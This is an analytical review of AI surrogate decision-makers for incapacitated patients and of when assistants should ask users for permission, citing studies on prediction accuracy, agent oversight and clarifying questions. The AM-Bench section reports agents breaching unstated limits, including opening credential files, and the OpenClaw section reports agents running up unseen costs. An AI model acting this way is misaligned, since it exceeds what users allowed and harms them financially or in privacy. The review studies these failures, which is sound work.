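Tests of language models have mostly used invented patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. They gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, 28 of each patient's choices between two treatments and had it predict 20 others. The same team ran a similar test in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), with 605 synthetic patients choosing between donor kidneys.

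| Decision | What the predictor knew | Match rate | Relatives on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuscitation (real people) | Survey data | Up to 70.6% | Partners did worse |
| Cancer treatment (synthetic patients) | 28 earlier choices | 70.5% | Not tested |
| Donor kidney (synthetic patients) | One earlier choice | 75.5% | Not tested |
| Donor kidney (synthetic patients) | Five earlier choices | 80.0% | Not tested |

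The cancer study concludes that GPT-4 is about as accurate as human surrogates, but the two were scored on different questions, because synthetic patients have no family who could attempt the same predictions. Synthetic patients may also be more consistent than real ones. In the kidney study, four extra choices per person raised accuracy by only 4.5 points. A model can't learn much about a person from one choice, so most of its accuracy probably came from knowing what patients in general prefer.

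A test with real people's moral judgements is less encouraging. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), showing language models 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney hardly improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time, so the examples evidently contained enough information, but the language models didn't use it. Claude used past choices much better in the lottery experiment, so the result may depend on the model or the task.

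### Fifteen people train a proxy

In four workshops described in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026), 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, trained a prototype proxy that ran on GPT-4o. Six couldn't name anyone they would trust to decide for them. Participants first chose the daily activities and goals of care that mattered most to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives quarrelling at the bedside. In each, they decided for or against resuscitation, read the proxy's recommendation and reasons, and gave feedback for the next round.

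Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a web page about a "patient co-pilot" now in development, repeats that figure. But participants said this after reading the agent's reasons. Their own choices, made beforehand, matched the recommendation in only 56 cases (75%). In the other nine of the 65 cases, they had first chosen the opposite and then agreed with the agent.

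The decisions that Sim and colleagues published also suggest that the agent did little more than repeat the participant's previous decision. From the second round on, its prompt included the participant's answers from the round before, and its recommendation matched that previous decision in 57 of 60 cases.

| Rounds two to five | Decisions | Agent's recommendation matched |
|---|---|---|
| Participant decided as in the previous round | 43 | 42 |
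| Participant changed their decision | 17 | 2 |

The agent matched 44 of these 60 decisions, while a program that repeated each person's last answer would have matched 43. The agent almost never anticipated that a new situation would change someone's mind, which is the main thing a proxy has to do. Participants partly noticed this. One said it "just followed what I want", and another wished it were more critical. A stronger model with a better prompt might well do better, but the 86.7% is not evidence that this agent could act as anyone's proxy.

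The workshops are more informative about what people would want from such an agent. Some participants wanted help making up their own minds, including descriptions of how much they would suffer and what their chances were. Others wanted to rehearse difficult situations or to use the agent to start a conversation with an elderly parent. A few wanted it to advocate for them. One man recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but in her last hours he panicked and told the doctor the opposite. One woman said she would trust the agent over a doctor, who she believed would have to attempt resuscitation.

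Another woman chose resuscitation in most of the scenarios, although she knew it often fails, because she wanted her children to know that somebody had tried. A predictor based only on her own comfort and survival would leave out this reason, even if it predicted her choice correctly.

Many participants drew the line at the final decision. One man who agreed with the agent in four of the scenarios still said that it couldn't make a decision about life support. Another trusted only doctors, and others thought that families would need to be consulted for their own peace of mind. Participants also asked for specific controls:

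- a human witness to the training
- percentages or conditional answers instead of a bare yes or no
- disclosure of who owns and runs the agent
- secure records that only the patient can open
- repeated tests, including recent ones

They were less sure whether the agent should keep learning. One woman liked the idea of a "buddy" that would grow older with her, but worried about continual learning and preferred the stability of a legal document. Sim and colleagues suggest specifying which inputs can change the agent's recommendations and who may supply them, and logging the reasons for major changes. They favour making the agent an advocate, which would restate and defend the patient's wishes but leave the decision to people.

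### Unhelpful or unnecessary?

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that personalised predictors (P4s) fail whatever data they have. A P4 is supposed to be accurate and to base its answer on values the patient expressed. If her messages and records reveal what she wanted, people can read them, so the predictor is unnecessary. If they don't, the predictor fills the gap with patterns from its general training data. It then works much like a population model, except that its answer may sound like her.

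Marchegiani illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. If she survives on life support, she will be paralysed. Suppose a month earlier she told a close friend she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed. A predictor might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family wouldn't learn from it when she had made the remark, to whom, or how seriously. Suppose instead that Alice spent years repeating her church's teaching against withdrawing life support, but recently confided her doubts to a friend. A model trained on all her writing would probably reproduce the view she had expressed most often.

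Marchegiani's alternative is a Patient Preference Retriever, which searches for evidence and leaves the prediction to people. It would turn the doctor's question into two opposing statements, such as "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and its negation. It would then convert the statements and the patient's writings into lists of numbers that represent them, and find the passages closest in meaning to each statement. Relatives and doctors would see the patient's exact words for and against treatment, with dates, sources and links. Marchegiani concedes that this could expose secrets, such as an affair, and other people's private messages. It could also leave a family undecided if the evidence is mixed.

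The claim that a predictor is unnecessary is weaker than it looks, because evidence can bear on a decision without settling it. In the lottery experiment, for example, someone who heard a person's 13 past choices would still have had to work out what she would choose next. The retriever leaves that work to relatives, who in the 2001 trial predicted no better after reading the patient's directive. A predictor is worth having if it draws better conclusions than relatives do from the same material. Marchegiani accepts in a note that whether it does is an empirical question, but thinks a predictor would also have to outperform the retriever, probably by a significant margin, to justify being less transparent.

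The "unhelpful" half is more convincing. A language model can give a fluent answer with no relevant evidence, and a distressed family has no way to tell. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a reply to critics, suggests that a predictor could cite its evidence. It might point to an email from 1990 in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive like that. This would help only if someone checked the email, since language models can invent quotations and reasons.

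The two designs could be combined. The software would first retrieve dated passages, then have a language model predict from those passages alone, and give no prediction if it found nothing relevant. This would preserve the context that fine-tuning discards. It would also avoid one of Marchegiani's objections to putting a patient's writings directly into a model's prompt, that years of messages wouldn't fit. Nobody has yet compared such a system with relatives, a plain retriever and a population model on the same patients, so the dilemma remains partly open.

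### Who would have the final say

Relatives seem willing to use a predictor if they can decide how to use it. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, interviewed 26 Americans who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Of these, 21 would support using a population model if it made surrogates more accurate, but 24 said the surrogate should decide whether and how to use it. Five feared it might become a way to deny patients expensive care, and one worried about bias against minorities. Some saw no need for it because they believed they already knew what the patient wanted, though surrogates who feel sure are often wrong.

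Patients may see this differently. Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which most patients preferred whichever method predicted their wishes more accurately, even over one that spared their families stress. If so, a relative who ignores an accurate predictor overrides the patient's wishes about how others should decide for her. They suggest that doctors could follow the prediction unless the surrogate objects. The prediction would then be the default, and relatives under stress may be at least as likely as patients to accept a default.

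Appointing a chatbot as proxy would take the decision away from relatives altogether. *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, considers appointing either a personal AI companion or a chatbot that has never learned the patient's values. It raises concerns about autonomy, bias, consent, family trust and physicians' well-being, and calls for clarity about such agents' legal status.

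The appointment answers one objection to predictors. According to Marchegiani, the philosopher Marco Annoni argues that respecting someone's autonomy requires not only guessing her preferences correctly but also that she expressed them through an act of self-determination. Appointing an agent presumably meets this requirement, while a hospital mining her emails after an accident does not. However, a patient who appoints an untrained chatbot has authorised a decision-maker that has no information about her. She would also need to understand what she was consenting to, and the people in Singapore who readily agreed with their agent had little reason to suspect that it was mostly repeating them.

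### What a proxy adds to a written form

A living will that mentions only ventilators doesn't cover feeding tubes. A predictor can give an answer in any situation, which addresses the weakness that did most to undermine living wills in hospital. The 2024 proposal counts this as an advantage over population models as well, which are likely to be most reliable for the scenarios in the survey. But a prediction about an unforeseen case is useful only if it is more accurate than a guess, and in the Singapore workshops the agent failed in the cases where the situation changed people's minds.

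A predictor's data can still be out of date. Earp and colleagues point out that a predictor could draw on a patient's messages from the past few weeks, whereas her directive may be many years old. Recent messages would help if she had just changed her mind, but not much if she was healthy until her accident, because she would have written them before she had ever been seriously ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* similarly distinguishes predicting what a patient now prefers for a future illness from predicting what she will prefer once she has it.

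Nobody can ask the patient whether the prediction is right. She may die without regaining capacity, and even if she recovers, the illness may have changed her views. Earp and colleagues would therefore test predictors on hypothetical cases, as researchers already test relatives' predictions. Where possible, they would also study patients shortly before the loss of capacity. These are reasonable tests, but projection bias would affect the hypothetical answers.

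Ballantyne and Style, two of the predictor's critics, suggest using it to draft an advance directive, which the patient would correct while she is still competent. She could catch its mistakes, but she might also accept prefilled answers without thinking them through. It would be safer for her to answer first and see the predictions afterwards, as the Singapore participants did, and to keep her original answers on record. She and her doctor could then focus on the answers that differ from the predictions, since either the prediction is wrong or she hasn't yet made up her mind.

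## Agents that ask: permissions, clarifying questions and interruptions

Instead of predicting what its user wants, an assistant can usually ask her, much as some doctors would rather help patients with decisions as they arise than rely on living wills. Every question takes the user's time, though, so an assistant needs a rule for when to ask. Suppose it would get a decision wrong with probability p, a mistake would cost the user L, and an interruption would cost her c. It should ask when

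p × L > c

Say the traveller's assistant is unsure about two details of her London trip. It has no idea whether she prefers an aisle or a window seat, so a guess would be wrong half the time, but the right seat is worth only $5 to her. It is 80% sure that she would accept a non-refundable fare, but a mistake there would cost her $300. Guessing would therefore lose her an average of $2.50 on the seat (0.5 × $5) and $60 on the fare (0.2 × $300). If she would pay $10 to avoid an interruption, the assistant should pick the seat itself and ask about the fare, even though it is surer about the fare.

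This rule is a special case of a more general one. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as

value of asking = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now

If the user's answer always reveals the right choice, asking reduces the expected loss by p × L. But people sometimes give answers they wouldn't stand by. If that happens with probability e, asking changes the chance of a mistake from p to e, so the assistant should ask only when (p − e) × L > c. On the hardest kidney pairs, people departed from their own usual answer 20% of the time, so an assistant that could predict the usual answer 85% of the time would do better not to ask.

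### Predicting what a user would permit

The best figures for p come from research on data sharing. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 American adults online and had them train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could pass certain data to a tool, such as a travel-booking service or a bank. For each kind of data, they could always share it, share it this time but be asked again, refuse this time but be asked again, or never share it. A quarter of the questions included data that the tool didn't need.

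The researchers then gave a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, some of a person's decisions and details such as age, education and attitude to privacy, and had it predict the rest of that person's decisions. They also gave it suggestions based on people with similar records, much as a shopping site recommends products. The last column of the table applies the asking rule, with the burden of an interruption set to 1. At 85.1% accuracy, the threshold is 1 / (1 − 0.851) ≈ 6.7.

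| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Ask if a mistake would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| No past decisions | 66.9% | 3.0 |
| Decisions on 1–4 earlier requests | 77.7% | 4.5 |
| Decisions on 4–16 earlier requests | 85.1% | 6.7 |
| The same, counting only confident predictions | 94.4% | 17.9 |

As in the lottery experiment, a few past choices were very informative. The first one to four requests, each of which could involve several kinds of data, raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, and all the later ones together added another 7.4. A model that always shared would have scored slightly higher than the 66.9% in the first row, because people had allowed sharing in 69% of the scored decisions. But that model would have a kappa of 0, while the published error rates imply about 0.31 for the model without past decisions and 0.67 for the one with all of them.

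The confident predictions covered 25.9% of requests. Accuracy on the rest must have been about 82%, so the threshold there is about 5.5. An assistant that acted alone only when confident would leave about three-quarters of the decisions to its user.

The average accuracy also combines two different mistakes, sharing what the user would have withheld and withholding what the user would have shared. At the same error rates, the user would have withheld about 7% of the items the model wanted to share and shared about 28% of those it wanted to withhold. Asking is therefore worthwhile before sharing if a mistake would be more than about 14 times as bad as an interruption, and before withholding if it would be more than about 3.5 times as bad. The harm differs too, because sharing a passport number can't be undone, while wrongly withholding it usually just delays a booking. For payment details,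 the model was right only 59.1% of the time, mostly because it withheld what people would have shared.

A more serious limitation is that Wu and colleagues scored only the "always" and "never" answers, which people gave about 45% of the time on average. The rest of the time, people told the assistant to ask again instead of setting a preset, and the 85.1% figure doesn't cover those cases.

An assistant that perfectly predicts a user's decisions can still serve her badly, because it would copy her mistakes. When people wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they shared it 78% of the time. The proportion of people who never chose "always share" also rose from 17% to 26% when the assistant requested unnecessary data. People who give an assistant permission before it has made any mistakes may therefore change their minds after its first one.

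### How experienced users supervise an agent

People who use an agent every day seem to move from approving its actions beforehand to stopping it when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses usage of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default requires the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

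Automatic approval is a preset and interrupting is a form of ongoing elicitation, so these users relied more on both. Anthropic takes the figures as a sign that experienced users are still watching, which is plausible, but they may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. The comparison is also between different people at different stages, and someone who gets through 750 sessions within five months of signing up may have trusted the agent more from the start. About 91% of experienced users' turns ran without interruption, but the data can't show how many of those turns someone should have stopped.

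On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons included clarifying a vague request (13%) and getting approval (11%). Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

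Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and they changed what they wanted in only 5% of interruptions. This suggests that within a single piece of work, the agent's lack of information was a much bigger problem than the user's changing preferences. The agent could probably have asked about some of the things users corrected.

Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in reducing friction, but its argument is fairly strong for programming, where users can test the result and usually undo it. On Anthropic's wider developer platform, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. The proportion would presumably be much higher for an assistant that sends messages and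 buys non-refundable tickets.

### Limits that nobody mentioned

An agent can only follow the asking rule if it detects that it might be wrong. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a request leaves something out. They wrote complete instructions for 48 office and computing tasks, then made versions in which the goal, the context or the limits on the agent's actions were vague or missing. In 20,160 runs, they tested five models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Z.ai (GLM) in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work.

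With complete instructions, agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to the limits in 98.7%. The table shows four of the six incomplete versions.

| What was wrong with the request | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Limits vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
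| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

An agent often can't continue without a goal, so it has an obvious reason to ask for one, but it can keep working when limits are missing. When they were missing, agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a limit the user hadn't stated.

The agents couldn't know the rules they were breaking, so the 4.7% doesn't measure disobedience. In one example, the complete instructions for scheduling a meeting forbade the agent to open certain protected files, and the tool's description warned that they contained credentials. The version without limits removed both the ban and the warning, and told the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful". An agent that opened the files was doing roughly what the request suggested. The test therefore exaggerates how often an ordinary request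 would lead to a breach, but it illustrates well why agents seldom ask about limits.

The agents got no reply to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of a reply by giving each run that asked a question the same agent's average result with complete instructions. By this estimate, replies would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2% when the limits were missing. How often an assistant asks also depends a lot on the harness, the product built around the model. One harness, NullClaw, asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, while the other three asked in 8.5% to 10.7%.

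This is a strong argument for standing limits. If the traveller's employer forbids sending passport scans to outside agencies, she has to tell the assistant beforehand, because it would have no reason to suspect a problem when a booking form requests a scan.

### Costs too small to ask about

The asking rule has another gap. Many small losses can add up without any one of them justifying a question. Users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, often complain about such losses. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about using OpenClaw. A language model, GPT-5 mini, classified each post by the main value at stake, such as affordability or privacy, and by whether the agent had supported it.

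Overall, the agent supported the value in 54.6% of posts. The figure was 67.7% for posts about human oversight, but only 35.3% for posts about what the agent consumed and what it cost, the lowest of 18 categories. People mostly disliked spending they couldn't see. One user found the agent calling an expensive model 48 times a day to check whether anything was scheduled. If each check cost 5 cents, no sensible rule would require the agent to ask permission for a single check, but together the checks would cost $72 a month.

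A spending limit that the user sets before a run deals with this problem, provided the software enforces it. An alert helps only if somebody or something acts on it. Another user had set an alert for messages that reached 40,000 tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, and still found messages exceeding 100,000.

The same reasoning supports narrow access by default, with the agent asking before it opens another account or folder. Many users would widen that access. One user was planning to give the agent a phone number and a debit card. Narrow defaults would mainly protect people who never look at the settings.

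These posts are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it happens. People who get a surprising bill are more likely to post than people who don't, and some users posted many times. Ma and colleagues also describe only what users reported, so an unexplained charge may sometimes have resulted from the user's own mistake.

### Training an assistant to ask better questions

If a user will answer only a few questions, the assistant has to choose the ones that matter most. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to do this for requests to draw a picture. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details from each, and had another model turn the rest into a short request. The assistant questioned a simulated user, which had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own full description.

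Its reward was the share of the missing details that this description recovered. The assistant made 32 attempts at each request, and training reinforced the attempts that recovered more than the average. Nobody had to label questions as good or bad. When the assistant could ask as many questions as there were missing details, recovery rose from 27.7% before training to 78.2% after. When it could ask none, recovery was 14.8% before and 13.6% after, so the assistant had learned to ask better questions but not to guess better.

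The trained assistant had more difficulty deciding when to stop, usually asking too few questions when it could choose the number. Recovery then fell by 7 to 13 percentage points across the settings tested. That isn't surprising, since its training had always fixed the number of questions. Its questions were also 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's, so each took more effort to read.

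The improvement also held with people. In 456 sessions, 76 participants described pictures they could see and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. With the trained assistant, they got closer matches, answered fewer questions and spent less time.

A user whose assistant asks how much honesty matters compared with tact may be forming a view as she replies. She has nothing to check her answer against, whereas a participant who has forgotten the colour of a car can look at the picture again. The simulated user never formed a view while replying, because its preferences were complete and fixed from the start.

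### Asking only when something looks risky

An agent can also act alone until it detects a particular kind of danger. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with asking every time and never asking. The study's 450 participants gave real personal information, including some they didn't want others to know. An agent then spoke for them in a simulated group chat, either with colleagues at a weekly meeting or with relatives planning a trip.

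For a third of the participants, the agent needed approval for every message. For another third, it sent messages by itself but held back any that a second model flagged as possibly sensitive. The rest could only watch. The researchers also varied whether they gave the agent all the information the person had supplied, none of it, or everything except what the person had marked as private. This last option is a standing limit, which the software enforced perfectly because the agent never received the private information.

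Participants felt more in control when the agent asked for approval only at risky moments than when they approved everything, although they actually had less control. Among people whose agent had full access, moving from constant approval to approval at risky moments lowered privacy concern by 0.79 points on the survey's scale. Keeping constant approval but blocking the agent's access to private information lowered it by 1.39 points. The preset block therefore reassured people more than better-timed questions did, though real software would rarely enforce a limit so perfectly.

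Zhang and colleagues also conclude that asking at risky moments helps people notice leaks. In that group, 68% of the people whose agent had full access recognised afterwards that it had revealed something they had marked as private, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who could only watch. But each of these groups had only about 50 people, so the difference between 68% and 62% is three people, with a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points. The result is compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or some harm.

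The 62% figure means that nearly four in ten people who could check every message didn't recognise that private information had gone out, even though the software highlighted sensitive messages for everyone. In the asking rule, e can evidently be very large when the agent asks the user to approve something it has already written.

Selective asking also depends on the detector's accuracy. This one gave only three false alarms in 2,250 messages, but it missed about one leak in six. A user who has learned that her agent stops when there is a problem may assume there is no problem when it doesn't stop.

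### Fatigue, steering and the order of questions

Interruptions become more tiring as they add up. Wu and colleagues cite a long line of research on people growing tired of permission requests on phones and computers, and Zhang and colleagues cite studies linking constant approval to decision fatigue. Tired users also answer less carefully, so extra questions can let more mistakes through.

Suppose an agent plans 100 actions, five of which the user would refuse. If it asks about all 100 and she is attentive enough to catch 60% of the bad ones, she stops three on average. If it asks about only the 20 riskiest, which include four of the five, and she catches 90%, she stops 3.6 with a fifth of the interruptions. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how quickly attention falls as an assistant asks more. The example shows how asking about every action could be both more annoying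 and less safe than asking about only the riskiest ones.

People presumably differ in how often they will put up with being asked. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated users with different interaction preferences, such as for confirmation and pacing. Agents that took these preferences into account scored 7.6% higher on average for user experience. This is weak evidence about people, because language models played the users and did most of the scoring. Still, how often an agent asks could reasonably be a separate setting.

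Questions can also shape the answers. When Claude Code offers a choice between approaches, the user may not think of one it left out. If the traveller's assistant asks, "Shall I say you have another engagement?", it suggests a lie that may not have occurred to her. "What would you like me to tell him?" takes longer to answer but is more likely to get her own view. If the assistant learns from her replies to leading questions, it risks recording its own suggestions as her values.

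In active learning, software picks each question to be as informative as possible given the answers so far. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, warn that this assumes a person's preferences are stable and don't depend on the order of the questions, their answers contain little noise, and the model can represent how they decide.

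Suppose an assistant wants to know how much extra the traveller would pay for a present from a seller with a good labour record, somewhere between $0 and $64. She says no to $32, yes to $16 and no to $24, so the assistant concludes that her limit is between $16 and $24. She then reads about conditions in one of the factories and would now pay $50. She says yes to $20 and then $22, and the assistant settles just below $24 because it has already ruled out everything higher. A random question about $40 would have revealed the change.

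Keswani and colleagues tested more sophisticated methods on simulated people choosing between kidney patients. When the patients had few features, one of the two active methods recovered well after preferences changed and still learned faster than random questions. When there were many features and preferences changed drastically, both methods did the same as random questions or worse. Small amounts of noise did little damage. The advantage over random questions could disappear if the software used the wrong kind of decision rule, such as adding up weights for someone who follows a series of yes-or-no tests.

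These simulations involved no real people, so they show when active learning would fail but not how often it does. People's kidney judgements changed only slightly over two weeks, which suggests that active learning would often work well enough for a first setup. It is riskier for an assistant that keeps learning for months, because the user may permanently change her mind in that time. To detect such a change, the assistant could occasionally repeat an old question or ask one well outside the range where it expects her limit to be, though some of these questions would seem pointless to her.
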